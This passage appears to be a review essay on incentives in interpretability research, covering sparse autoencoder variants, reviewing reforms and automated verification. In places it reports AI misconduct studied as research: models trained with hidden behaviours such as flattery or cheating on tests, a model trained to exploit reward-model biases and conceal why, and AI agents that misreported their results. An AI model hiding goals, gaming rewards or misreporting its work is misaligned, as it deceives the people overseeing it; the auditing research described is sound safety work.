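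If agents speed up variant papers more than findings papers, the gap in the worked example grows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a variant paper now takes one month and a findings paper takes four. A year's work then produces either 12 variant papers, with 3.6 expected acceptances, or three findings papers, with 0.75. Even if reviewers accepted all three findings papers, the total would no longer reach 3.6.

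*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. Authors choose between exploratory research and research designed for acceptance, and reviewers choose between checking carefully and relying on superficial signs of quality. An author's payoff is the chance of acceptance times its benefit, minus the cost of the work. In an illustrative example, acceptance is worth 1, exploratory work costs 0.2 and acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, and these rates are reversed for superficial reviewers.

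If every reviewer is careful, exploratory work yields 0.45 and acceptance-oriented work yields 0.35. Acceptance-oriented work yields more once over a quarter of reviews are superficial. If both kinds of work took the same effort, that threshold would be half of reviews. If authors can write two acceptance-oriented papers for every exploratory one, acceptance-oriented work yields 0.70, compared with 0.45 for exploratory work, even when every reviewer is careful.

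These numbers are invented, like those in the worked example, and the categories don't match methods and findings, because authors can design a findings paper for acceptance too. But both examples show that fair reviewing may not be enough when one kind of paper takes much less work to produce.

Automated reviewing could favor either new methods or findings about models. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as reviewers focus more on technical validity than human experts do and tend to overlook novelty. A technique's novelty might therefore count for less, but a variant paper with complete tables for several models would look technically sound. Variants could also become less attractive to authors if anyone can produce a new SAE overnight, because reviewers and employers may stop giving much credit for one. ICML has already announced measures against splitting one piece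 of work into several papers.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing figure is how long each kind of paper takes. Researchers could estimate it by asking authors when they started, or by comparing the date of a project's first commit with the paper's submission date. If findings took no longer than variants, the incentive argument would depend almost entirely on reviewers' preferences, and the evidence for those is weak.

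The release of Gemma Scope could help test whether the cost of training SAEs has held back findings about models. It made SAEs for Gemma 2 freely available, while other open models of similar size had no comparable set for some time. If cost was an obstacle, the ratio of SAE-based findings papers to papers on new SAE variants should have risen more for Gemma 2 than for those models. Researchers would have to account for Gemma 2 being popular for other reasons.

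A more direct test of career pressure would compare researchers' papers before and after they move from universities to companies or get permanent academic posts. A fall in the share of methods papers would support the incentive argument. If the share stayed the same, personal taste or belief in the tools would be a more likely explanation, although people also choose jobs that suit the work they already want to do.

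Researchers' reactions to the negative results of early 2025 don't clearly show whether they sincerely valued SAEs for their usefulness. Those who did might be expected to lose interest when SAEs did badly. But someone who keeps proposing variants may be responding to what conferences accept, or may think, as Chanin does, that SAEs did badly because their designs need improvement. Asking authors in advance what result would make them stop would help distinguish these explanations.

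## The case for methods papers without findings

A defender of methods papers without findings can accept that publication incentives push researchers towards new methods and still argue that the results could be good for the field, because some techniques that are unused today will matter later. The defender has to show that a technique can be worth publishing before anyone has used it to learn something about a model, and showing that interpretability is worthwhile doesn't establish that.

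### Curiosity and Venetian glass

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to the DeepMind team's pragmatic approach with a story about glass. Bau compares pragmatic research to the work of craftsmen on the Venetian island of Murano, who in 1600 were grinding very clear glass into lenses for spectacles. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker, Hans Lipperhey, applied for a patent on a spyglass, and a year later Galileo built his own in Venice. By grinding better lenses he raised the magnification from threefold to twentyfold, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary after he showed that it could reveal ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and found craters on the Moon and moons around Jupiter.

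Bau thinks interpretability researchers are in a similar position. AI gives people a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart, so researchers should use their tools to study what thinking and belief are, even if nobody needs the answers yet.

The analogy supports part of the defence well, because nobody who improved Murano glass for spectacles could have known that it would help to change astronomy. The analogy also gives some support to small improvements, since Galileo's telescope was a better version of an existing instrument and a threefold spyglass would probably not have shown him Jupiter's moons.

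But the glassmakers and Lipperhey made things people already wanted to buy, and Galileo used his improved telescope to make discoveries within months. None of them spent years refining an instrument without using it. Galileo could also tell when his telescope had improved, because anyone who doubted that he had seen a distant ship could wait for it to arrive. A researcher who lowers an SAE's reconstruction error has no equally direct way to check that the SAE now shows her more about the model.

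Bau's examples of curiosity-driven work are mostly findings, such as research on where a language model stores facts. His essay is therefore a better defence of findings that have no use than of methods papers that lack findings. One reader objected that Galileo was hoping to settle questions he had long struggled with, rather than being idly curious. Bau agreed and revised the essay to mention the debate over whether the Earth orbits the Sun.

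### Whether researchers should plan for impact

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a more general argument in a comment on the DeepMind team's 2025 post. The team had advised researchers to choose projects by working out how they could help advanced AI go well. Ngo thinks this reasoning steers people away from important discoveries. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before they had their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would produce benefits within ten years.

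In the post, Nanda's team had anticipated a similar objection, that the most valuable insights come from undirected exploration. The team said this might be true and that some of the field should work this way, but still expected such work to be over-represented because many researchers find it the most appealing. The team advised curious researchers to explore freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then try to show that what they found makes some concrete task possible or correctly predicts the result of an experiment.

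It is hard to tell from experience whether exploratory or focused projects are the better choice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one exploratory project in 100 produces a breakthrough worth 500 units and the rest produce nothing, while every focused project is worth 3 units. Exploratory projects are then better, because they are worth 5 units on average. Yet 100 of them would have a 37% chance (0.99^100) of producing no breakthrough. If a breakthrough were worth only 200 units, exploratory projects would average 2 units and focused projects would be better. Someone looking back on 100 failures could not tell which case they were in, because the failures are equally likely in both.

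The team's claim is also about the next researcher to join the field, not the average one. If curious researchers are already following the most promising leads, one more will have worse odds than one in 100. Ngo could therefore be right about where breakthroughs come from while the team is right about what the next researcher should do. Neither side measured how much exploratory work the field does, and the team acknowledged that it is hard to judge whether such work is over-represented.

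Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's, replied that the great majority of progress comes from approaches that Ngo had called "marginalist". Ngo then clarified that he wanted more scientific work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, as opposed to engineering. He is therefore unlikely to support papers on SAE variants. In the same discussion, he suggested that AI research as a whole had put understanding cognition on hold to optimise more legible metrics. Reconstruction error, which many SAE variants are designed to lower, is a very legible metric.

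The two-week limit may be too strict for some groups. Nanda's team considers Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic unusually successful at exploratory work, although Lindsey finds concrete tasks useful mainly as a final check and is wary of focusing on them earlier. But his group explores in order to explain something about a model, such as why it behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, so this is again an argument for open-ended searches for findings rather than for methods papers without them.

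### Methods that came before theory

Deep learning is a closer precedent for methods papers without findings. Researchers found network designs and training procedures that worked long before anyone could explain why, and the theory is still incomplete. Perhaps interpretability researchers should also build many methods and learn from them what makes a good explanation.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider this unlikely, because explainability lacks the clear signal of progress that more accurate predictions gave deep learning. They expect more ad hoc methods to add to the confusion. Their survey of users provides some support, since 44.1% of respondents said one difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

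They also consider the objection that it is too early for foundations. If many current methods are broken or misleading, theorems about them would waste effort, and it might be better to try something else. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and ways to evaluate future methods, which researchers can work on without assuming that today's methods are any good.

The reply to the deep learning precedent is persuasive where researchers can judge a method only by proxy metrics. But it implies only that the field needs a way to measure progress, which is less than a full theory. For example, researchers can plant a hidden objective in a model and test whether a method helps investigators find it. They could then try many poorly understood methods and keep the ones that work, much as researchers did in deep learning.

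Improvements to AI models could be another such signal. Potts argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability has already led to many. Besides induction heads and register tokens, he cites the way language models track word order. Early transformers gave each position in a text its own code. Researchers who studied the models and their learned representations identified the limits of this scheme and developed alternatives, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. He also credits causal abstraction, a framework for matching a model's internal steps to a simpler explanation, with improving steering.

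These examples are good evidence that analysing models can be useful, but weaker evidence for publishing methods without findings. Induction heads and register tokens were discoveries about models. Potts counts the work on position codes as interpretability "in a broad sense", which includes informal analysis that many engineers would call ordinary model development. Causal abstraction is his best example in defence of publishing methods alone, because it is a general method that others could build on.

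Potts also reminds sceptics that neural networks, number theory and information theory all once seemed irrelevant. That is a reason not to dismiss a whole field, but it is little help in deciding which of the field's papers deserve publication. Potts himself wants researchers to analyse problems that matter, rather than choose only toy problems that illustrate a method and hope somebody else finds a use for it.

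### Judging a tool on the wrong job

A method can also look useless because people tested it on a task it does badly. Peng and colleagues make this argument about SAEs, which did poorly against simple baselines at detecting and steering concepts. In those tests, the researcher starts with a known concept, such as basketball players or the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are much more useful for discovering concepts the researcher doesn't already have in mind.

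Defenders of methods papers attribute the poor results of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in probing and steering to how the methods work. An SAE calculates its latents from the model's activations, so the latents can't contain information that the activations lack, and they usually lose some. A probe trained directly on the activations therefore starts with an advantage. Prompting steers chat models well because developers train them to follow instructions. But neither a probe nor a prompt gives the researcher a list of concepts she hadn't thought of.

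One of the position paper's two main examples is a project led by Movva, a co-author, on what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the text, picked out the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. Each description became a hypothesis, for example, that headlines about protest get more clicks. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, sorting the text into topics, or counting short phrases, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

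The other example is Anthropic's work on how a Claude model writes rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it was planning the rhyme. Experiments that changed the model's activations supported this. Instead of SAEs, Anthropic used a closely related method that rebuilds a later layer's output from an earlier layer.

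Errors also matter less in discovery. Suppose the "protest" latent misses a third of the headlines about protests. A monitoring system that relied on it would miss them too. But a researcher who only wanted a hypothesis could label the headlines herself, test whether those about protests get more clicks, and stop using the SAE.

The distinction reconciles many of the results, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also reports that SAEs at first seemed promising for noticing spurious correlations and badly constructed datasets, which is closer to discovery than to detection, but simple baselines then achieved similar results. Peng and colleagues also recommend SAEs for finding how two models' outputs differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares an SAE-based procedure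 for this with one that uses a language model instead, and finds the latter competitive.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent didn't know the behaviour in advance, so this is discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best additional tool, which has another model write varied openings for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of target.

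SAEs did help with one set of models, which had learned to be sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent succeeded in eight of 16 runs, up from one, although three other tools raised this to 14 or 15. In another case, the SAE pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a good clue because the model was cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable investigator might get more from the same SAE, so the results partly reflect how well the agent used its tools.

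In an online discussion, Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher and a co-author of *AuditBench*, raised a different objection to the earlier negative results. He argued that even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar data, so that test was weak evidence of whether SAEs had found the right concepts. Nanda replied that the test was only one of several failures, and that if SAEs were excellent, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them. Marks's objection is reasonable for any single test, but it gets weaker as SAEs give disappointing results on more kinds of tasks.

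None of this gives much support to papers on SAE variants. Peng and colleagues group SAEs and closely related methods under one name and expect the best design to keep changing, so their case doesn't depend on any particular variant. If SAEs are best at discovery, researchers who propose new variants should test whether their design helps people discover more, which reconstruction error doesn't measure.

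### From the first SAEs to a hidden objective

The history of SAEs is a good test of the claim that methods become useful long after they are invented. Researchers were training SAEs on images by 2011, and by 2014 others had published the TopK rule, ten years before OpenAI applied it to language models. In 2023, two teams applied SAEs to small language models and found latents for things like Arabic text. agarriga's blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* describes the burst of work that followed, which included TopK, BatchTopK, "ghost grads" (a way to stop latents from dying during training) and crosscoders, which are used to find concepts that several models share.

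For the auditing exercise in 2025, Marks and others at Anthropic gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the secret objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They invented a research paper listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and included documents about it in the model's training text. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Nanda's team later listed extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs.

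That success came only two years after the first language model SAEs, which looks like a good result for a method that had no obvious use in 2023. Later work makes it less impressive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text without them. The SAE may have been working as a search engine for incriminating documents.

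Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the task with a new agent and with an SAE trained only on generic text. The SAE did not reliably help, whether or not the agent could also search the training data. The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

It is unclear how much the many SAE variants contributed to the original success. Changing the SAE's training text determined whether the agents succeeded, and no published comparison of variants shows an effect that large on this task. But some of the small changes were probably necessary, such as the measures that kept most latents in large SAEs from dying.

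Lower reconstruction error may have mattered less, because researchers found a way to work with imperfect SAEs. When tracing how a model produces an answer, they can treat the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct as one more component, an idea agarriga credits to Marks. The SAE's error doesn't matter for the question being studied if that component has little effect on the answer, but if the effect is large, the researcher knows not to trust the explanation. Anthropic used this approach in the study that included the rhymes.

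agarriga still wants researchers to try many more designs, for example SAEs that use earlier words to decide which latents should be active, and regards SAEs as the best attempt so far to find a model's concepts. This comes from someone whose own research SAEs did not help at all. Researchers could test the case for variants directly by repeating the auditing task with several designs, from the 2023 baseline onwards, all trained on the same text. If the newer designs found the objective more often, the work in between would look much more worthwhile.

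### New kinds of tool and small changes to old ones

The tool that helped in the repeated auditing task was a new kind of method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA has two parts, both starting as copies of the model under study. One part describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other estimates the original activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, as it does for SAEs, but the researcher reads a few paragraphs instead of a list of latents.

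Agents with an NLA found the hidden objective even without access to the training data. The NLA's training text did not include the invented documents either, although the NLA started as a copy of a model that had learned from them. The result calls for caution because the researchers were testing their own method and changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. NLAs also make up details, and one trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. When agents could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

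The NLAs in the paper explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations, compared with about 80% for SAEs by agarriga's estimate. The figures come from different models, so they can't be used to rank the two methods, but a reviewer who judged NLAs by reconstruction alone would have seen no improvement and might have rejected them. The case for methods research is most convincing in situations like this, because existing metrics were designed for existing tools and nobody can know in advance what people will do with a tool that gives them a new kind of information.

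The NLA paper would have met a requirement to include an application, because it had several. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian during testing, and NLAs suggested the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The first SAE papers on language models would have had more trouble meeting the requirement, because a list of concepts in a very small model solved no practical problem. But they showed that researchers could find understandable concepts without naming them first, which was new enough to be worth publishing.

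The argument that a new method's uses are hard to predict is much weaker for a typical SAE variant, which does the same job as its predecessor. A paper introducing a variant can reasonably state what a researcher should be able to do with it that she couldn't do before, and test that. The Matryoshka SAE paper meets this standard fairly well, because it set out to reduce absorption, a known fault, and showed that the new design did so. The BatchTopK paper showed lower reconstruction error but left open what researchers could do with the new version.

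Small changes can prove useful much later, as TopK did after ten years. But people can reuse any public idea, whether or not it appeared at a prestigious conference. In Chanin's overnight experiment, for example, Claude used a 2010 algorithm. For most variants, a workshop paper with working code would keep the idea available.

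## Requiring a worked application, and other proposed reforms

If a workshop paper is enough for most SAE variants, reviewers at the main conferences need a way to pick out the methods papers that deserve more. One way is to ask for a worked application in the same paper, which could mean a few weeks of extra work or a year of it, depending on what reviewers accept. There are three versions:

- **Question rule:** the authors use the method to answer one question about a real model.
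- **Comparison rule:** the method does this better than prompting, probes or fine-tuning.
- **Action rule:** somebody acts on the answer.

Nobody seems to have proposed any of these as a fixed condition for acceptance, but each has a close relative in print.

The question rule is closest to the first three points of a five-point checklist by Moshkovitz and colleagues. They want authors to define precisely what they are explaining, make a claim that some experiment could refute, and test whether the explanation matches what the model does. Many SAE papers would struggle to meet the first of these, because one of the checklist's standard bad examples is a paper that extracts "human-understandable concepts" without defining a concept. In the last two points, Moshkovitz and colleagues go further than the question rule and want authors to describe a concrete real-world use and test the method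 there with its intended users. They accept that no single paper may satisfy all five points. Where a user study is impossible, they would accept an automatic test validated against a real task.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind comes closest to the comparison rule. It advises researchers to start from a proxy task, a concrete task with a checkable outcome, and to choose one where success would convince them that they had made progress on a larger goal. They should then spend a few days trying prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop a new method only if these fall short. The team accepts complicated methods that beat simple ones on an important task, but it doesn't accept lower reconstruction error as a proxy task because it can't see what larger goal that would serve. This advice is for choosing a project, so a reviewer who applied it would be judging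 a choice the authors had made months earlier.

For the action rule, the nearest proposal is the six-step checklist by Orgad and colleagues:

1. Define the problem that the research should eventually solve.
2. Identify who could use the result, such as developers, doctors or regulators.
3. Propose concrete actions.
4. Where possible, carry out the action and show its effects.
5. Test on large models and realistic data.
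6. Check that the result beats standard baselines, holds in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact and is useful to its audience.

The sixth step includes the comparison rule. Orgad and colleagues object to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with one another. Hardly anyone outside the team has read a paper before it comes out, so the fourth step makes the action rule workable by letting the team act on its own result instead of waiting for a developer to do it.

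### One SAE variant under the three rules

Suppose a doctoral student has designed a new SAE variant. On Gemma 2 2B it explains 74% of the variance with 40 active latents, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. Her draft contains the usual curves and five latents with clear labels, including one for France. (The results in this example are invented.)

To find a question that meets the question rule, she asks the model for the capitals of 190 countries, and it gets 40 wrong. Many of the wrong answers are the country's largest city, such as Sydney for Australia or Istanbul for Turkey. One of her latents is active both on text about largest cities and when the model answers "Sydney". She predicts that removing this latent will change the answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra" and that removing random latents will not. She then tests the prediction on all 40 errors, checks that the 150 correct answers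 stay the same, and tries some simpler fixes.

| Change to the model or prompt | Errors corrected (of 40) | Correct answers lost (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the largest-city latent, new SAE | 22 | 3 |
| Remove the matching latent, BatchTopK SAE | 21 | 3 |
| Remove a random latent (average of ten) | 1 | 2 |
| Add "the capital may not be the largest city" to the prompt | 29 | 1 |
| Fine-tune on the capitals of US states | 35 | 4 |

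The student has met the question rule. Many of the model's errors depend on a representation of the largest city, and the experiment could have shown otherwise. She needed only a few more weeks and one graphics card. But the older SAE gives the same result, so she has learned something about Gemma without showing that her variant helped.

Her paper fails the comparison rule. One line in the prompt corrects 29 errors and fine-tuning corrects 35. With only 40 errors, the gap between 22 and 29 could be chance, but she would have to show that her SAE is better, and the table doesn't show that. She also didn't need an SAE to form the hypothesis, since anyone reading the list of wrong answers might have noticed the pattern. She could look for another task, perhaps a set of errors whose common cause isn't visible in the answers. Or she could publish the result about capitals as a finding and reduce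 the variant to a paragraph. Critics of methods papers would probably be happy with either.

The action rule would take her the longest to meet. She would have to find someone with the problem, such as the maker of a geography quiz, and specify a change to their product. She would then make the change, test it on real users' questions, probably with a larger model, and check that other answers didn't get worse.

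Her paper could fail the comparison rule and still pass the action rule. The quiz company might read about the largest-city errors and add the line to its prompt. Under Orgad and colleagues' definition, that counts as an action if the company would not have added the line otherwise. A finding can be useful even when the method that produced it is a poor way to fix the problem, so a reviewer who insisted on the comparison rule would reject some papers that people would have acted on.

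Some prominent methods papers already meet the question rule. NeurIPS (2026) gave one of its four main-track Best Paper awards to Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, who introduced a way to compare how two networks organise information. Common measures depend on how the representations sit in the surrounding space, so they can miss differences between networks that solve the same task. Their measure instead compares distances along the curved surfaces on which the representations lie. They used it to distinguish computations that networks had learned under different training regimes, and to study diffusion models. One award, chosen from about 85 candidates, can't show what reviewers usually prefer.

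### What could go wrong

Any of the rules would weaken the incentive to write variant papers by making each one take longer. In the earlier invented example, a researcher could expect 0.9 acceptances from a year of variant papers, compared with 0.375 from a year of findings papers. If the question rule added two months to each variant paper, the researcher could write two a year instead of three, and expected acceptances would fall to 0.6. The gap would narrow even if reviewers' preferences stayed the same. It would widen again if AI agents could produce the applications as quickly as the variants.

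Authors could satisfy the rule with a token demonstration, and it would then change very little, since 76% of the explainability papers surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues already claimed some practical impact. Reviewers would need to know which demonstrations to reject. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn against treating a visualisation as validation and against vague claims that a method "helps trust". They also cite a 2023 review in which one in three papers relied entirely on anecdotes. For the student, a picture of the largest-city latent lighting up on "Sydney" would be a token demonstration. A real test would be to remove the latent and compare the effect with that of removing random latents. A reviewer can see within minutes whether a paper contains such a test, but it is harder to judge whether anyone wanted to know the answer.

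Authors can still cherry-pick among real tests. Suppose the student tries ten questions about Gemma, her SAE has nothing to reveal about any of them, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. She then has a 40% chance of at least one publishable result. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) advises auditors to check that researchers evaluated on random or complete sets of data and reported negative cases. The student did this for the capitals by testing all 40 errors. But if she first looked at currencies, rivers and presidents and found nothing, she should report that too, and a reviewer can't tell whether she tried other topics first. Letting someone else choose the question would be safer, though few authors would accept the delay.

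The worry that small groups lack the resources applies much more to the action rule than to the other two. Large models, realistic data and user studies are expensive, but adding a line to a prompt takes almost no effort, and linear probes take little compute to train. Nanda's team notes that this is why simple techniques often suit researchers outside the big companies. Comparing SAE variants already takes a lot of compute, so reviewers who wanted an application could ask for fewer points on the curve in exchange.

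Requiring a worked application might exclude theorists, since a researcher who proves that no SAE can recover a certain kind of feature may have no model to study. An explicit exemption for theory would fix this, and it could borrow its wording from NeurIPS, which tells reviewers not to penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments. Someone proposing an SAE variant could add a theorem to exploit the exemption, but reviewers would then judge the paper mainly on its proofs. Bau objects that nobody can foresee which curiosity-driven work will prove useful. His objection is strongest against the action rule but weak against the question rule, because most of his own examples answered questions about models.

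Nanda's team acknowledges that researchers can overfit to a proxy task, just as they can to reconstruction error. For example, a lie detector might catch a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss any model that deceives people without announcing it. The team recommends regularly looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without serving the real goal, and replacing the task when that happens. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly want researchers to treat the value of sparsity or stability as a hypothesis, and to test whether a better score helps people do a particular job.

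If each paper's authors choose their own question, the field can't optimise for a single number. But authors can choose whichever question makes their method look good, and readers can't easily compare two methods. A shared task has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers could ask for both a self-chosen question and a shared task, though this would mean more work for authors.

The objections are weakest against a mixed rule, under which authors must answer one question about a model and report how simpler methods did, but don't have to beat them. The student could then publish her table as it stands, and readers would see both the finding and the weak case for her variant. No major conference seems to have tried such a rule, so whether it would improve the field is a guess. Organisers could run a simple trial by asking reviewers of a random half of interpretability submissions which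 claim about a model the paper establishes. If methods papers without findings scored lower in that half than in the other, the question would have changed reviewers' behaviour. It would take a longer trial to see whether authors also changed what they submit.

### The NeurIPS contribution types

NeurIPS has instead tried changing how reviewers read different kinds of papers. In 2026, authors in the main track chose one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results. NeurIPS kept a single review form but told reviewers to interpret its criteria differently for each type. Authors cannot change the type after submission, so a paper submitted under the wrong type is still reviewed as that type.

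The Use-Inspired type should raise the reward for applications. NeurIPS sets these conditions:

- The use case comes from needs that people outside the NeurIPS community already had. Authors must not construct it to show off a method.
- The task, method and measurements fit that use, even if the data are unfamiliar to machine learning researchers.
- Authors compare any new method with the approaches people commonly use, including those that involve no machine learning.
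- A new combination of old methods can count as original, but authors who apply existing methods must analyse why their choices did or did not work.

A reviewer who followed these instructions could not dismiss an application as "merely engineering" just because its method was old. The conditions also protect well against token demonstrations, but they are awkward to apply to interpretability. The conference's two examples are estimating the height of forest canopies and imitating a climate model, where the users are clearly outsiders. A study of why chest X-ray models fail in a new hospital would qualify. A tool that helps AI companies find hidden objectives in language models might not, because many of its users attend NeurIPS. The student's quiz company would count as an outside user only if it had the problem before she started looking for one.

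To meet the high bar for Negative Results, authors must explain a failure through careful experiments, proofs or both, not just report it. The result must also contradict something many people believe and change how researchers approach an important question. But authors "need not identify a path to mitigate the negative finding", which directly addresses the demand for a solution from the reviewers Bowers quoted.

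Requiring findings to be surprising puts replications at a disadvantage. The first careful demonstration that SAE probes perform worse than ordinary probes might have qualified in early 2025, when many researchers expected the opposite. A second demonstration on a new task would surprise fewer people, even though the DeepMind team changed its plans because several groups had found similar results. The student's discovery that a prompt beats her SAE would almost certainly not qualify.

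Concept & Feasibility papers present highly novel ideas that are too broad to validate in a single paper. Their claims still need strong support, and NeurIPS directs partly supported ideas to workshops. A new kind of tool, such as the natural language autoencoder, might fit this category even before it had many uses, but another activation rule for SAEs would not.

NeurIPS has no paper type for findings about models. It gives *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a well-known study of pruned networks, as an example of a General paper, although the study is empirical. A study of how Gemma 2 retrieves capitals would also be a General paper, and would compete with new methods under the same criteria. Those criteria don't require a new method, but the type system does nothing to favour findings.

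The reform's effect now depends on whether authors choose the new types and reviewers follow the instructions. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 main-track papers at the December conference, about 49% more than the year before. That total isn't broken down by contribution type, so it doesn't show whether Use-Inspired or Negative Results papers did well. Judging the reform would require submission and acceptance counts for each type. Even equal acceptance rates would be hard to interpret, because authors with weak negative results may have chosen General to avoid the higher bar.

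### Credit for studying a model

Biecek and colleagues want conferences to list model analysis, which is missing from the NeurIPS types, as a category in their calls for papers. Reviewers would judge such papers on the rigour of the analysis, the reliability of the evidence and how well the findings transfer. This would change the incentive that critics care about most, since a researcher could get full credit for explaining a model without inventing anything. It would also take little work, because organisers would only have to add a category and rewrite some instructions, as NeurIPS has just done for other kinds of work.

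If reviewers treated the condition about transfer as essential, they would reject the kind of single-case study that Biecek and colleagues admire in neuroscience, and perhaps the analysis of the COVID-19 models too. It would be better to let authors show either that a finding generalises or that the model itself is important enough to study. Biecek and colleagues hint at this when they mention "high-impact" models.

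Biecek and colleagues also ask organisers to create shared venues for researchers who test whether models work, those who explain how they work, those who change their behaviour and those who study how training shapes them. An auditor who finds a fault in a medical classifier may never meet the interpretability researcher who could explain it. They acknowledge that merging these groups too early could dilute their expertise, and point to the Society for Neuroscience, which gave anatomists, physiologists and psychologists a common forum while keeping their fields separate.

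Biecek and colleagues want funders to provide long-term support for shared catalogues of models, datasets and findings. One possibility is a site like Wikipedia where each entry documents a single finding about a specific version of a model and links to the code and data. The student could enter her result about largest cities there, and someone studying the next Gemma model could check whether it still held. A non-profit consortium would run the site, verify contributions and coordinate the disclosure of dangerous faults. They take the idea partly from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that computer attackers use, which has become a standard reference in security.

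A catalogue would make other people's results easier to find and reuse. It would do less to reward contributors, unless employers started to count entries. Biecek and colleagues present no data on the effect of any of these changes. They argue from how other sciences developed, and those sciences differ from machine learning in many ways, including how long their objects of study stay in use. A catalogue entry about a model that its developer withdraws a year later may have little value, though many open models remain available for much longer.

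### Reviewing that continues after publication

Lan and colleagues start from a case in which ordinary peer review was not enough. Two papers that had passed review gave conflicting explanations of how a small network learned group operations, a kind of algebra. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed.

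Lan and colleagues want an online platform where this kind of checking is continuous. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts, small corrections and unfinished experiments, and others could comment on them or continue the work. If the same mistake came up in many discussions, someone could propose a guideline, and others would argue for or against it with links to experiments. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on, and if researchers refuted an assumption, it would warn everyone following a claim that relied on it.

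Suppose a dozen papers cite high automated interpretability scores as evidence that their SAEs found real concepts. After Heap and colleagues showed that SAEs trained on random models can get similar scores, the platform would flag all twelve papers. Readers now have to know about the later paper and make the connection themselves.

This would give researchers more credit for checking other people's work, which now brings little prestige and rarely leads to a paper. Each user would have a public record of reviews, replications and negative results, similar to a programmer's record of code on GitHub. Lan and colleagues hope this record could serve as part of a CV. They want the guidelines to stay minimal and open to revision, partly because they accept that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

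The plan depends on employers as much as on researchers. Employers with little time to read an applicant's own papers are unlikely to read her comments on other people's. They might look at a total score instead, which would give users a reason to post many easy comments. If few people used the platform, they would find few errors, and others would have little reason to join.

The platform has no users yet, so there is no evidence that it would work. Lan and colleagues plan to test the idea, possibly through surveys and workshops. Existing discussions on public forums are a reasonable precedent. For example, readers' comments there led Heimersheim to correct his figures for k-means clustering. A better archive would help people find such corrections, but it would not stop conferences from accepting new SAE variants based on their curves.

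### Running the code

Reviewers rarely have time to run the code, so they mostly judge what authors write about their experiments. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that runs the code for mechanistic interpretability research, using Anthropic's Claude Code. It checks whether the conclusions match the evidence, tries to reproduce the results, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model.

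They tried it on 30 pieces of research. AI agents produced 20 of these, half by replicating published studies and half by investigating open questions, and people wrote the other ten. Human experts applied the same pass-or-fail checklists for comparison.

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Agreement between system and experts | above 80% in every area |
| Average agreement without access to code, or without running it | about 45% |
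| Failures the experts found | 87 |
| Of these, failures the system also found | 67 |
| Further failures that only the system found | 51 |
| Average time per piece for an expert | 2.2 hours |

Agreement of 45% on pass-or-fail checks is no better than tossing a coin. The restricted versions marked too many items as failures, so running the code made the system more lenient as well as more accurate.

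Some of the problems were serious. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the system got 0.72 when it replicated the work by following the stated instructions. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. Another agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" its explanation of a model's behaviour, although the components it had identified achieved −4.2% of the full model's performance. A human-written project had published results on resistance to attacks without including the code for them.

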